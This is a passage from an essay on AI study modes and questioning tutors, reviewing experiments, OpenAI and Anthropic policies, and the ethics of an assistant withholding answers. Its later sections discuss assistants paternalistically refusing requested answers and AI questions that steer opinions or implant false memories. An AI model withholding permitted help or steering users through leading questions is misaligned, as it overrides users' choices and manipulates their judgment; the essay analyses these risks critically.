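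The effect is large and appeared in every experiment. It was just as strong when the advice appeared unprompted, as AI summaries do above search results. People with AI were also right less often. In the second experiment, without money at stake, they answered correctly 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people without AI. Yet their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6.

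Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on fewer questions and got more of them right. But when a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the second and third experiments, people who had AI advice and money at stake were right 16 or 17 percent of the time, and they still almost always answered.

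This comes closer to measuring independent judgment than a score on a fractions test does. People can do well at deciding when to decline without knowing anything about films. They only need to notice that they don't know the answer and, if a chatbot offers one, ask themselves whether the chatbot is likely to know. Because the advice was wrong, the experiments can also separate trusting the AI from being right, which isn't possible when the AI is usually correct.

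Sensible delegation remains a possible explanation, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the bad advice rules it out. The participants had no easy way of knowing how bad the advice was, and chatbots can answer many questions about films. When the researchers put their questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right about the others. It isn't foolish to expect a chatbot to get the colour of a uniform right. The clearest sign of poor judgment is the participants' very high confidence, since they had little evidence that this particular AI was reliable on such obscure details.

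None of the experiments included an assistant that asked questions. Researchers could easily add one that asked people for their own answer first, or asked how an AI could know the colour of a turtle in a little-known animated film. Such questions might help, but the second experiment suggests that a question intended to make people reflect can push them to answer instead. Participants in that experiment had to rate their confidence after every answer, and even those without AI declined to answer much less often than in the other experiments. The researchers suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing, and when they removed them in the third experiment, people without AI declined more often.

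### Decisions that depend on values

Film trivia questions have correct answers, but on moral and political questions an assistant can't steer people towards the right answer without first taking a side, so asking questions seems especially suitable there. The statements in Danry's study were about divisive subjects, but participants judged only whether the reasoning was valid, and someone can see that an argument about equality is bad without changing their mind about equality.

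*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) deals more directly with values. In the study, 270 secondary-school students considered how a community should respond to climate change, weighing cost, fairness and what people owe to future generations. Some classes investigated the problem with an AI assistant, others did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and the rest had ordinary lessons.

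The assistant asked students for evidence and reasons, raised objections and interests they had missed, and refused to make the decision for them. The printed questions matched the assistant's as closely as possible, so comparing the students who used each gives some idea of what a conversation adds to a worksheet.

Gousopoulos scored students' reasoning on seven steps, from defining the problem to checking how a plan is working. All three groups improved, and the AI group improved most. Its advantage was large over ordinary lessons and moderate to large over the printed questions. Within the AI group, students who more often checked the AI's claims against the provided sources improved more.

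The study needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its results. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups instead of individual students, so differences between classes or teachers could account for part of the gap. The AI group also had a short lesson on how to question a chatbot's claims, which may have improved their reasoning by itself. One of the AI group's clearest advantages was in considering the people a decision would affect, but the assistant had been prompting them to do this, so they may have only learned which topics to cover instead of how to reason better.

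The scores measured how well students reasoned, but not which policy they favoured. Both matter here, because an assistant can improve the structure of people's reasoning while moving them all towards the same conclusion. Jakesch and others found that writing with an opinionated model shifted people's opinions in this way.

A direct test would randomly assign people to an assistant that argues for a view, an assistant that asks questions, or no assistant. Researchers would record people's opinions before, just after and some weeks later, and have judges who don't know which group each person was in rate the reasons people give. If the questioning assistant worked as intended, people should end up with better reasons for a range of views. Researchers would also have to check which way opinions changed, because if nearly everyone who changed their mind moved the same way, the assistant's questions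 would probably be steering people toward one view.

### Training the person instead of the assistant

These designs all try to improve people's thinking by changing what the AI does. Another option is to teach people to reason before they open a chatbot. In *Training Novices to Think, or Giving Them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues tested this with 1,053 first-year economics, management and finance students at Bocconi University in Milan. They randomly assigned students to training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), both, or neither, and gave everyone a real merchandising problem.

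Causal reasoning here means working out what follows if an assumption is true, explaining why one thing should lead to another, and considering what would have happened otherwise. The researchers looked for all three in students' answers. They also measured the answers' quality, closeness to experts' solutions, and number of different ideas.

According to OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), access to ChatGPT raised the quality and coherence of students' work, while the training broadened the range of their ideas. This is plausible, because a chatbot is good at producing a well-organised answer but may give much the same ideas to thousands of students who ask the same question. A broader range of ideas is useful because a student who has considered several possible causes has more than one place to start.

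Bocconi University reports that trained students kept using the causal reasoning they had just learned when they had access to ChatGPT, and that combining the training with ChatGPT strengthened some aspects of their causal logic.

OpenAI collaborated on the research, and the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making*, lists four investigators from the company. The team registered the trial in advance, and a finding that a human skill adds something ChatGPT doesn't does little to promote the product. But the trial ran for only three days in October 2025. Students may have applied the training because it was fresh in their minds, so it would be useful to know how they reasoned a few months later.

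The trial compared having ChatGPT with not having it, so it can't show whether training works better than a questioning assistant. It does suggest that teaching could provide some of the gains people hope to get from such assistants. Training also has the advantage that people can apply it elsewhere. A reader who has learned to ask what else changed in a town that banned phones from its schools can ask the same about claims from a newspaper, a politician or a chatbot that only gives answers.

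## Whether people choose these modes

People may pick a questioning assistant from a menu, get one from a teacher who has planned a lesson around it, or find it already on when they open a chat. When a direct answer is easy to get, many people take it, though the evidence comes mainly from ordinary chatbots rather than from study mode and competing products. Teachers can get whole classes to use a questioning assistant, and OpenAI now lets parents turn one on for their children at chosen times.

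### When the mode is optional

When OpenAI launched study mode, a blogger quoted the announcement and added, "So, a mode no one will ever use, then." OpenAI could test that prediction by counting how many people turn the mode on, but the usage figures it has publicised cover other features. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI adds teen safety & learning tools to ChatGPT*, reports OpenAI's claim that 18 million people a week use its interactive mathematics and science displays, but gives no figure for study mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promotes study mode heavily but doesn't give one either.

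The 18 million figure is a poor estimate of how many people would choose a learning tool. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the displays can appear when someone asks about a topic such as the Pythagorean theorem. Users don't have to look for them or give up a direct answer to get them.

Tarre also reports OpenAI's claim that almost 90 percent of ChatGPT's weekly teenage users turn to it to learn, look things up, build skills or get things done. That category is too broad to be much use here, because it could include both a student who asks for practice questions and one who asks for a finished essay.

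Even if published, the share of a chatbot's conversations that use its study mode would be hard to interpret. If 2 percent of all conversations used the mode, but only 10 percent were about something the user wanted to learn, the mode would be used in a fifth of the conversations it was meant for. The share would also leave out people who ask an ordinary chatbot to quiz them or give them a hint, and it would include people who turn on study mode and then press it for the answer.

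The clearest indirect evidence comes from the second fraction trial by Liu and colleagues, who told people to use the chatbot however they liked. Of the 271 people who said they had used it, 70 percent said they mainly wanted answers and 30 percent hints or clarifications. The chat logs offer some evidence that people reported their use honestly, since 31 of the 37 who said they hadn't used the chatbot had never sent it a message.

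These people had little reason to want hints, so it is a little surprising that so many asked for them. They had signed up for a paid online task and got $3.40 whether or not they learned anything about fractions. That comes to $13.60 an hour at the expected 15 minutes, but someone who copied the answers and finished in 10 minutes would earn $20.40 an hour.

Students seem more likely to ask for explanations when they have something to gain from learning. At Middlebury, where correct test answers earned prize-draw tickets, more AI users asked for explanations or similar help than had the AI do the work. In the Turkish trial, where practice problems counted towards grades, most first messages to the answering chatbot asked for the answer or repeated the question. The researchers measured these choices differently, but the results suggest that what people ask for depends on what they expect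 to gain.

None of those experiments offered a separate questioning mode. The experiment by Maier and colleagues came closer, because for most participants the assistant gave a complete answer only on request. Messages about these requests led participants to make fewer of them, so a well-timed reminder can reduce how often people ask for answers, at least during a single session.

The two-year Khanmigo study by Oreopoulos and Low is less encouraging, since students seldom used the tutor. It is hard to know how much of this was because they disliked hints. Students may also ignore a tutor because the lesson is going well, or because asking a neighbour is faster than typing a question.

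### Liking a tutor and choosing it

People who have used questioning assistants often speak well of them. Students in the Turkish trial were willing to give up more exam time for the chatbot that gave hints than for the one that gave answers. In the fencing-problem experiment by Asher and colleagues, people with the Socratic tutor were less frustrated than people who read explanations. After noticing that study mode had disappeared from ChatGPT, the Hacker News user smokel wrote of it in *Tell HN*, "I really liked it".

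Most of these ratings come from people who were given an assistant that asks questions but not one that gives answers. A student who enjoys using a tutor that gives hints on a school laptop might still open ordinary ChatGPT at home. To measure that preference, researchers would have to give the same students both assistants for a few weeks and record which one they opened, ideally for homework as well as before exams. The ratings do at least suggest that people will tolerate being asked questions.

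### Why people may pass it over

Time is the most obvious reason. The Socratic tutor in the fencing experiment nearly doubled practice time, and even the faster groups had to try each problem before they saw its solution. A student who pastes a problem into an ordinary chatbot can skip that attempt and may finish in seconds.

Copying an answer also helps right away, with homework due tonight, while the benefit of working it out doesn't come until an exam next month. The Turkish students who used the answering chatbot did worse on the exam without noticing, so other students may not expect copying to hurt them either, and would then have no reason to look for a way to prevent it.

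A third obstacle is that a student who opens ChatGPT because they are stuck and tired must first decide that they would rather have questions than an answer. Dataconomy noted at the launch that study mode depends on students being committed to learning and engaging with the material instead of just trying to finish. The students who turn it on on their own may therefore be the ones who least need the encouragement.

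Message limits can be a small disincentive to using these modes. According to OpenAI's help page, study mode comes with no extra messages, so a user who needs six exchanges to solve a problem uses more of a limited allowance than one who asks for the solution. This should matter less since August 2026, when OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for its free and cheapest plans, subject to safeguards against abuse.

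Sometimes people avoid the mode for a good reason. The sales representative in the survey by Lee and colleagues wanted finished work because they had a daily quota to meet. Low use among people like that would be very weak evidence about whether students would choose it.

### When a teacher assigns it

In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of the 871 students in the Guided Learning classes completed at least 12 hours. *Teaching with Gemini* contrasts this with the roughly 5 percent of people who usually take up a new tool or programme voluntarily. It cites an article on education by Laurence Holt and a study of financial education for that figure.

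The comparison overstates what the trial can show about Guided Learning's popularity. The students' mathematics teachers had put it into two lessons a week, and the research team counted hours from attendance records, so a student reached 12 hours mainly by coming to class. The students' accounts also didn't include ordinary Gemini, so they never had to choose between a tool that asked them questions and one that gave them answers.

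However, 12 hours was a demanding threshold. Two lessons a week came to 90 minutes, or exactly 12 hours over eight weeks, so a student who missed even one lesson would fall short unless the teacher held extra ones. About 100 of the 871 students joined after the first test, and some of them would have had little chance of reaching 12 hours.

So many students reached that point because teachers went beyond the 12 hours the researchers had requested. Classes averaged about 15 hours, and some had more than 24. The teachers chose to add those hours, so the extra time is better evidence of enthusiasm than the 69 percent. But it is evidence of the teachers' enthusiasm, not the students', and a teacher may value a tool for different reasons than a 13-year-old does.

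Students also talked to Gemini less than the hours suggest. If students sent half of the trial's 113,344 messages and worked in pairs throughout, each pair sent around 130 messages in 15 hours, or one every seven minutes. Students spent much of each lesson on other activities, as the researchers intended.

Interest didn't obviously fade during the trial. In the second week, the average conversation had about 10 messages, counting both sides. By the second-to-last week it had about 22, and the total number of messages per week had risen even though students were starting fewer conversations. Longer conversations might mean students were more engaged or were taking longer to make progress. The trial also lasted only two months, so the novelty of a tablet may not have worn off.

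Teachers' comments also suggest that students wanted to use the computers, but leave it unclear whether they wanted to be asked questions about fractions. In focus groups held after the trial, 11 teachers relayed requests to give more students access. One described children who met him outside after a cancelled lesson and told him, "We want to go and play with the lab."

### What the teachers contributed

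The teachers removed most of the obstacles a student faces alone. They set aside the time, so no one had to choose between Guided Learning and finishing early. They also chose the topic and wrote the first prompt, including details such as the students' grade and country so that Gemini could reply at the right level. A student at home has to do all of this before getting a useful question back.

During the lesson, teachers helped pairs who couldn't put a question into words and changed activities as students' needs changed. They already knew the children, and the report calls that relationship a foundation for learning. It may also have led students to try harder, if the LearnLM team is right that students do so for a teacher they respect.

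Each of the 12 schools also had a field monitor, who charged the tablets, prepared them before lessons and fixed technical problems. Most schools that bought such a tool wouldn't have a monitor. If the tablets weren't charged, attendance at Guided Learning lessons would probably fall, whatever students thought of Guided Learning.

Of the 16 to 20 people in the teacher focus groups, 13 described using Gemini to prepare lessons, and one said it had ended a long struggle with writing lesson notes. Outside the lessons, teachers seem to have wanted finished material, much as office workers do. Some also said they had learned new ways to teach familiar topics.

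On some ChatGPT Edu accounts, which OpenAI sells to universities, an administrator can require study mode for ordinary conversations, and the option to choose it then disappears from the menu. Students can still avoid it by using Projects (collections of related chats), custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, or a personal account. A university that required study mode could report very high use, but it would learn almost nothing about whether students wanted it.

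### Study mode's place in ChatGPT

Where a company puts a mode affects how many people learn that it exists. ChatGPT's study mode was easy to find at first. California State University, Northridge, told students in *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available* to open "Tools" beside the message box and choose "Study and learn". In March 2026, OpenAI's release notes still listed study mode among ChatGPT's learning tools.

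ChatGPT's Study Mode had apparently gone from the menu by May 2026. On 12 May, Blockchain.News' *ChatGPT Study Mode removal sparks learning risks* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, had noticed its quiet removal. An old web page still turned it on for anyone with the link. A few hours later, Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told Mollick the mode still worked if a user typed "/study" or "/learn".

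Both articles are secondhand, and the later one dates study mode's official page to 2023, two years before the mode existed. The Hacker News post independently supports the claim that the menu item disappeared, but it is undated. OpenAI's release notes mention neither a removal nor a return. This omission isn't strong evidence against Mollick's account, because the notes also leave out the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, which did happen.

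OpenAI may have dropped the menu item because few people used it, which would be some evidence of low demand, but nothing published so far confirms this. It may instead have lost the item while rearranging the page; it had moved other controls into the message box two weeks before Mollick's report.

The change made little difference to people who knew the command, but students who had never heard of study mode were unlikely to find it without a menu item to show them it was there. Blockchain.News attributes a related argument to Mollick: skilled users can instruct an ordinary chatbot to act as a tutor, but most people, including students, just ask their question.

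By October 2026, study mode was back in the menu, according to OpenAI's help page, although it was still less prominent than at launch. On the web, users type "@study", or press a plus sign and type "study" to search the menu. Android users also have to search, while iPhone users can pick it from a list if it appears there. This arrangement mainly suits people who have already decided to use study mode, because users have to know about a feature to search for it.

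### Study hours for teenagers

Most adults had to look for study mode, but OpenAI was making it harder for some teenagers to avoid. Tarre reported that by July 2026, parents who had linked their account to a teenager's could make study mode the default for every new chat. In August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens and replaced that setting with study hours, which are times chosen by a parent or the teenager when new chats start in study mode.

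OpenAI puts people into ChatGPT for Teens automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. But study hours start only if somebody chooses the days and times, and a parent who wants to do this has to link the accounts first. Take-up is therefore still voluntary, but it depends on the family instead of the teenager. Parents who set study hours may mostly be those who already supervise homework, just as students who turn on study mode may already be keen.

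Study hours are also easy to get around. They don't apply to Projects, GPTs or conversations the teenager has already started, so a student who wants an answer can reopen an old chat. Students can also use another company's chatbot. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, teenagers can disconnect their account from their parent's, though the parent gets a notice. Parents can't read the conversations, so they won't see whether study mode asked questions or gave the answer.

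A default can still matter when it is easy to escape. During study hours, study mode is on by default, so a student has to make an effort to avoid its questions rather than to get them. Someone with a small doubt about a chemistry problem may not bother. A parent who wants something firmer can set quiet hours, but these block ChatGPT altogether, so the student can't get help from it either.

OpenAI added a second measure that doesn't depend on parents. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes "responsible homework reminders", which appear when a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment and direct the student to study mode. This solves part of the timing problem, since the student doesn't have to think of study mode before getting stuck.

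The reminders resemble the messages that Maier and colleagues tested, but that test was an experiment with adults. A teenager who sees the same reminder every evening may soon learn to dismiss it, as people do with cookie notices. ChatGPT also has to infer whether a request is homework, and a student can disguise homework by changing a few words.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how many families set study hours or how many teenagers follow the reminders. The company could test the effect of a default fairly easily by starting new chats in study mode for a random half of the teenagers who agreed to take part, letting them turn it off, and recording how many did so over a school term. A test without AI at the end of the term would show whether those who kept study mode on had learned more, and an intention-to-treat comparison would include those who turned it off.

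### What companies gain from answers and from questions

Most of ChatGPT's users aren't studying, and OpenAI competes for them partly on speed. In April 2026 it introduced Fast answers, which gives quicker replies to common factual questions and is on by default. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model and advertised that it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". These changes make sense for someone who wants to know who has won the most Super Bowls, but they also make an assistant that replies with a question seem slower.

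A company that irritates students with questions risks losing them to a rival that answers at once. Edutopia reported in February that the team behind ChatGPT agrees the standard version tends to work as an "answer machine". OpenAI could change the standard version for everyone, but students could switch to another chatbot in seconds. No company can remove the temptation of instant answers alone, so each has a reason to keep its questioning mode optional.

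Advertising could give companies a reason to promote these modes or to avoid them. During 2026, OpenAI extended ads on its free and cheapest plans to several more countries, including Canada and the UK. A tutor that asks questions has longer conversations, which might leave room for more ads, but each extra reply costs money to produce. If students find the questions tiresome and come back less often, the company shows fewer ads while still paying for the longer conversations.

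The commercial case for questions depends more on parents, schools and universities, who often decide which tools young people may use and worry more about lost learning than a student with a deadline does. Technology companies also face growing scrutiny over young users, as Tarre notes, so a visible study mode helps OpenAI answer critics. A company can gain a good deal from announcing one even if most students leave it off.

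OpenAI also introduced interactive quizzes in August 2026 and flashcards in September, which people may find easier to accept. Both make students recall an answer before seeing it, which is the kind of effort the Bjorks recommend. Students who ask for a quiz expect questions, so they may find them less frustrating than students who asked for a solution. It would be useful to know whether students who avoid study mode use the quizzes.

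Companies sometimes base defaults on what users already choose. In September, OpenAI changed the permission setting for new connections to its health feature so that ChatGPT asks for approval less often, saying that more than 70 percent of the feature's users had already chosen this. If OpenAI set ChatGPT's default reply style the same way, and users behaved like the people in the fraction trial, direct answers would become the default, with a similar share of users choosing them. OpenAI has mostly made study mode the default where a parent or a university can choose it for the student.

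## When an assistant should teach and when it should answer

A student who turns on study mode, or a parent who sets study hours, has decided that the assistant may respond with questions. In an ordinary chat nobody has made that choice, so the developer's default determines whether someone who asks for an answer gets one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules relevant to these cases, and both companies lean towards doing what the user asked, with exceptions for people who want to learn or who might regret the request.

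### What the developers' rules require

The current version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, might not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to get better at something, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

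Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. Anthropic describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and supporting someone's growth as a sign of real care. Giving a hint to someone who asked for an answer could be paternalistic or could support their growth, and Claude has to judge which from the context. Anthropic considers the risk of being too unhelpful just as real as the risk of being harmful, so holding back isn't automatically the cautious choice.

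OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the current version, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the general principles of the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) aimed instead to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool. The newer wording adds something because a person can have complete freedom to customise a chatbot and still lose the ability to manage without it.

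The new Spec is still based on being faithful to what people intend, which doesn't mean taking them literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model can apply priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it has to make those assumptions visible so the user can correct them.

An example in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* is closer to teaching. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask one question, then place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask anything. The same approach would suit a student who has said "don't let me copy answers before the exam", who would get one reminder and then the answer.

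The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should also check with a person who might not endorse a request on reflection, which is nearly Anthropic's test. But thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The dessert example has that weakness because the user stated the rule in advance, which most people who ask a chatbot for an answer haven't done.

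Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has made a similar admission about its models and the Spec.

### The argument for questions by default

Someone who finds these rules too permissive could argue that taking answers can weaken people's ability to do things alone. People value that ability, but they won't protect it when the answer is one message away. On this view, the assistant should protect it for them by asking before it answers.

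Some experiments, though not all, support the claim that giving people answers can weaken their abilities, mainly for skills they were practising at the time. But this claim would be true even if answers did harm in only one request out of fifty, so it doesn't by itself justify a default that applies to all fifty.

People value some of their abilities, but not all of them, and they will put only so much effort into them. A man who wants his tenancy agreement translated from Portuguese may wish he knew the language but not want to start learning it tonight. The argument for teaching applies only when a particular person wants to keep a particular ability, and an assistant often doesn't know which abilities those are. Some abilities matter more to other people than to the person who has them. Patients are safer if a nurse can calculate a dose when the computer is down, whether or not the nurse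 cares about arithmetic. That is a good reason for a hospital to require practice, but the hospital can do so without having a chatbot quiz every nurse who asks for a dose.

The claim that people won't protect their abilities is hard to test. Most chatbot users in the fraction trial mainly wanted answers, but that may be because they didn't care about fractions, not because they lacked willpower. To find out, researchers would have to ask people beforehand what they wanted to be able to do, or ask them later whether they regretted the choice. The Turkish students seem to have been mistaken rather than indifferent, though the evidence is slight. Their exam counted towards their grades, and they didn't notice that the chatbot that gave them answers had left them worse prepared.

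Even if people value an ability and fail to protect it, that alone doesn't justify an assistant in withholding answers. Asking questions instead would have to work better than less intrusive measures, and in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, a short message was enough to change what people asked for. The assistant would also need the authority to decide. Teachers have it because parents and a school have given them that job, but a chatbot has it only if the user, or someone responsible for the user, has granted it.

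The argument is stronger when it comes to mistakes, because wrongly withholding an answer is easier to undo than wrongly giving one. A user who wanted an answer but got a question can reply "just tell me" and lose a few seconds, while a user who wanted to work the problem out can't forget the answer once they've seen it.

Suppose 100 people ask for the same solution, and 20 of them would rather have tried the problem first. If the assistant adds one line offering a hint, the other 80 lose perhaps ten seconds each, or about 13 minutes in total, and the 20 get a chance to practise. That seems worth it. If only one of the 100 wanted to try, the others would lose over 16 minutes in total to give one person that chance. So a short offer makes sense when many of the people asking are likely to be learners, as with a problem in textbook wording. A long series of questions takes far more of people's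 time, so the assistant needs a much better reason to ask them.

### Delegation, paternalism and emergencies

Most requests aren't attempts to practice a skill. Anthropic states that the vast majority of Claude's interactions involve everyday tasks such as coding, writing and analysis. A person who asks for a spreadsheet formula or a polite email to a landlord is usually delegating the job, as they might to a colleague.

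People often delegate and learn on the same task. A junior programmer who has an assistant write a function is still learning to write them, and may lose practice at finding errors, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. This gives the assistant some reason to ask questions, but it mainly supports the programmer or the employer setting aside time for learning. The assistant still can't tell from the request which functions are worth the programmer's time. OpenAI raised the same difficulty in its October 2025 Spec when it asked whether a request for code calls for a detailed explanation or just code that runs. Its solution was a default that the user or the context can override.

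Paternalism is a more principled objection. Philosophers usually call an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Withholding an answer from a competent adult fits this description fairly well. The adult has chosen to ask for the answer, and the assistant could easily give it but declines only because its developer thinks they would be better off without it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not enough to justify compelling them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI cites the value it places on "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as a related reason for having models follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result.

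Teaching a user who only wants an answer is a mild interference, because the user can insist or open a different chatbot. It is still presumptuous, just as it would be for a shop assistant to keep asking customers to reconsider, even with another shop next door.

A better reply is that a student who turns on study mode has agreed in advance that the assistant may refuse to give answers. Holding the student to that decision respects it, even when the student later asks for the answer. This is a strong defense of optional modes, but it doesn't justify questioning someone who never agreed to it.

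Mill also thought that if a man is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, others may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The Turkish students who didn't notice the harm are in a similar position. But where harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought others should warn the man and let him decide. One copied answer does little harm, if any, so the bridge example supports an assistant giving a one-sentence warning and then the answer.

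John Stuart Mill excepted children, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect, from his principle of liberty. If the second exception covered a tired student at midnight, it would also cover most adults with a deadline, and little of the principle would remain. The exception for children is much easier to apply, and it makes a hint-only tutor far easier to justify in a school than with adults.

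Withholding an answer can also do direct harm. If someone writes that one side of their father's face has suddenly drooped, the assistant should tell them to call an emergency number. He may be having a stroke, and asking what they think the cause is would delay treatment. Any sensible advocate of Socratic tutors would agree, but the assistant has to recognise the emergency from a few typed words and will sometimes fail. Answering by default makes those failures less harmful, because the person still gets an answer instead of questions that delay help.

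Doctors ask questions to learn things that only the patient can tell them, not to make the patient work out the diagnosis. An assistant should likewise ask about things only the user knows whenever the right advice depends on the answer.

### Applying the test of endorsed reliance

An assistant can take a middle course between always answering and always asking by supporting the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. But it has to guess what those are, and it may substitute what its developer thinks the person ought to want. According to Clubic, OpenAI considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what users really want. The assistant can reduce this danger by going on what the person has said, stating its assumptions, and asking when it can't tell.

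A pupil might paste in ten fraction problems and ask for the answers. The pupil may never have mentioned wanting to learn fractions, but the exercise has no other purpose, since the teacher already knows the answers. The assistant can reasonably infer that supplying all ten would defeat that purpose. It could ask the pupil to try one, help with the step that goes wrong, and show a full solution after a real attempt. If the pupil has done nine and is stuck on the last, a worked example may be more useful than another hint.

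The right response also depends on who is asking. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, so a pupil should normally be using Claude through a school or another company's product. The operator (the organisation that set Claude up) can restrict it to giving hints. An adult who pastes in the same ten problems may be a parent checking homework, and should get the answers.

A programmer writes at four o'clock that a payment page is failing and the fix has to go out by five. The assistant should supply the fix and point out any other bug it notices, as Anthropic recommends. Even if the programmer said last week that they wanted to learn this library, they would hardly endorse a lesson that kept payments failing for an hour. The assistant could fix the page now and offer to explain the fix tomorrow. Even in a hurry, the programmer probably wants a sentence on what changed and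 how to test it, because they are still responsible for the code.

A voter who asks which of two candidates has the better housing policy presents a harder case, because the question mixes facts with values. The assistant should say directly, with sources, what each candidate has proposed and what similar policies have done elsewhere, since few voters would want to search two manifestos as an exercise. But choosing between lower rents and more open countryside depends on what the voter cares about, and many people would be uncomfortable to find they had left that choice to a chatbot. The assistant could describe who gains and loses under each plan and ask the voter which of those effects matter most.

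Clubic reports that under an OpenAI rule, users who have described themselves as committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court ruling, unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view. Some voters would be happy, even on reflection, to take a chatbot's recommendation, as people do from a newspaper or a trade union. But people usually know where a newspaper or union stands, which is much harder to know about a chatbot.

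Suppose a patient describes a mole that has changed shape over two months. The assistant should tell them at once to have a doctor look at it, and why. It might then ask whether the mole bleeds, if the answer would affect how soon they should go. Hardly anyone wants to get better at diagnosing moles, but if the doctor later offers a choice of treatments, the patient may well want to make that decision themselves. The assistant may be able to help them prepare by asking what they fear and which side effects they could live with.

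### How questions can steer people

Whoever picks the questions a voter is asked has a good deal of control over the voter's conclusion, even though asking looks neutral. The classic illustration is in Plato's *Meno*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long, which has an area of four square feet. He asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, and Socrates gets him to see that this would make sixteen square feet instead of eight. The boy then tries three feet, which makes nine, and admits that he doesn't know.

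Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make a larger one. He draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square. Each diagonal cuts a square of four square feet in half, so the tilted square contains four halves of two square feet each, or eight square feet. The boy agrees step by step that the diagonal is the side they were looking for. Socrates claims that he has taught the boy nothing, and that the boy's opinions were his own all along.

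That is hard to accept. The boy produced the two wrong answers himself, but Socrates drew the diagonal without the boy suggesting it, and most of the boy's replies from then on amount to "yes". By the standard researchers now apply to AI tutors, this counts as leaking the answer.

Still, the boy didn't have to trust Socrates, because he could count the half-squares, and they wouldn't have come to eight if Socrates had drawn the wrong line. Political questions rarely allow a check like that. If a voter wants help thinking about rent control, an assistant might ask who will repair the flats if landlords earn less, or what happens to a family whose rent rises by a third. Both questions are fair, but several about repairs will push many voters against rent control, and several about families will push them towards it. Either way, they may feel they reasoned their way there alone. If the assistant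 had stated that rent control leads to fewer repairs, the voter could have asked for evidence, but a question can suggest the same thing without anyone having to defend it.

An experiment on memory shows how strongly an AI's questions can mislead. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some then answered questions from a generative chatbot, including five misleading ones, and formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group. The researchers wrote those questions to mislead, and remembering a video is different from judging a policy. The experiment is good evidence that leading questions from an AI can work, but it doesn't show how often ordinary assistants ask them.

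An assistant can also mislead by accident. In the study by Danry and colleagues, the AI asked a question that assumed a false claim about Britain's Equality Bill. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update to the Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. An assistant needs to check the premises of its own questions as carefully as those of the user's.

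Developers can limit steering by having the assistant ask questions from more than one side. The assistant could also invite the voter to choose what to examine, or to question the assistant. These measures don't make the questions neutral, because somebody still decides which sides to include, but they make that decision easier to see.

### Giving the answer with its evidence

An assistant could avoid much of this trouble by giving its answer openly, along with the evidence for it, the best evidence against it and how confident it is. Users get what they asked for and can dispute it because the assistant has stated its claims. This suits the programmer, the patient with the mole and the factual part of the voter's request. The assistant also has to guess much less about what people would endorse on reflection.

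The strongest objection to this approach is that people may take the answer and skip the evidence. That may be why explanations helped less than questions did in the study by Danry and colleagues. If most users do this, providing evidence protects the developer from accusations of hiding the reasons but does little to improve users' judgment.

Later in Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa, a city in northern Greece, will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way. But he says correct opinions tend to run away until a person ties them down by working out the reason for them. Someone who has only read the reason may lose it too. This is a serious problem for a student or a guide, but it hardly matters to a traveller who needs to reach Larissa once.

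When an assistant can't tell which of these it is dealing with, it could ask for the person's own view in a single line and then give the answer with its evidence, whatever the person replies. This is hardly paternalistic, because people who want to try first get the chance and nobody has to argue for an answer. However, a user who replies "don't know" every time gets no practice, and a great many users could be doing that after a month of daily use.
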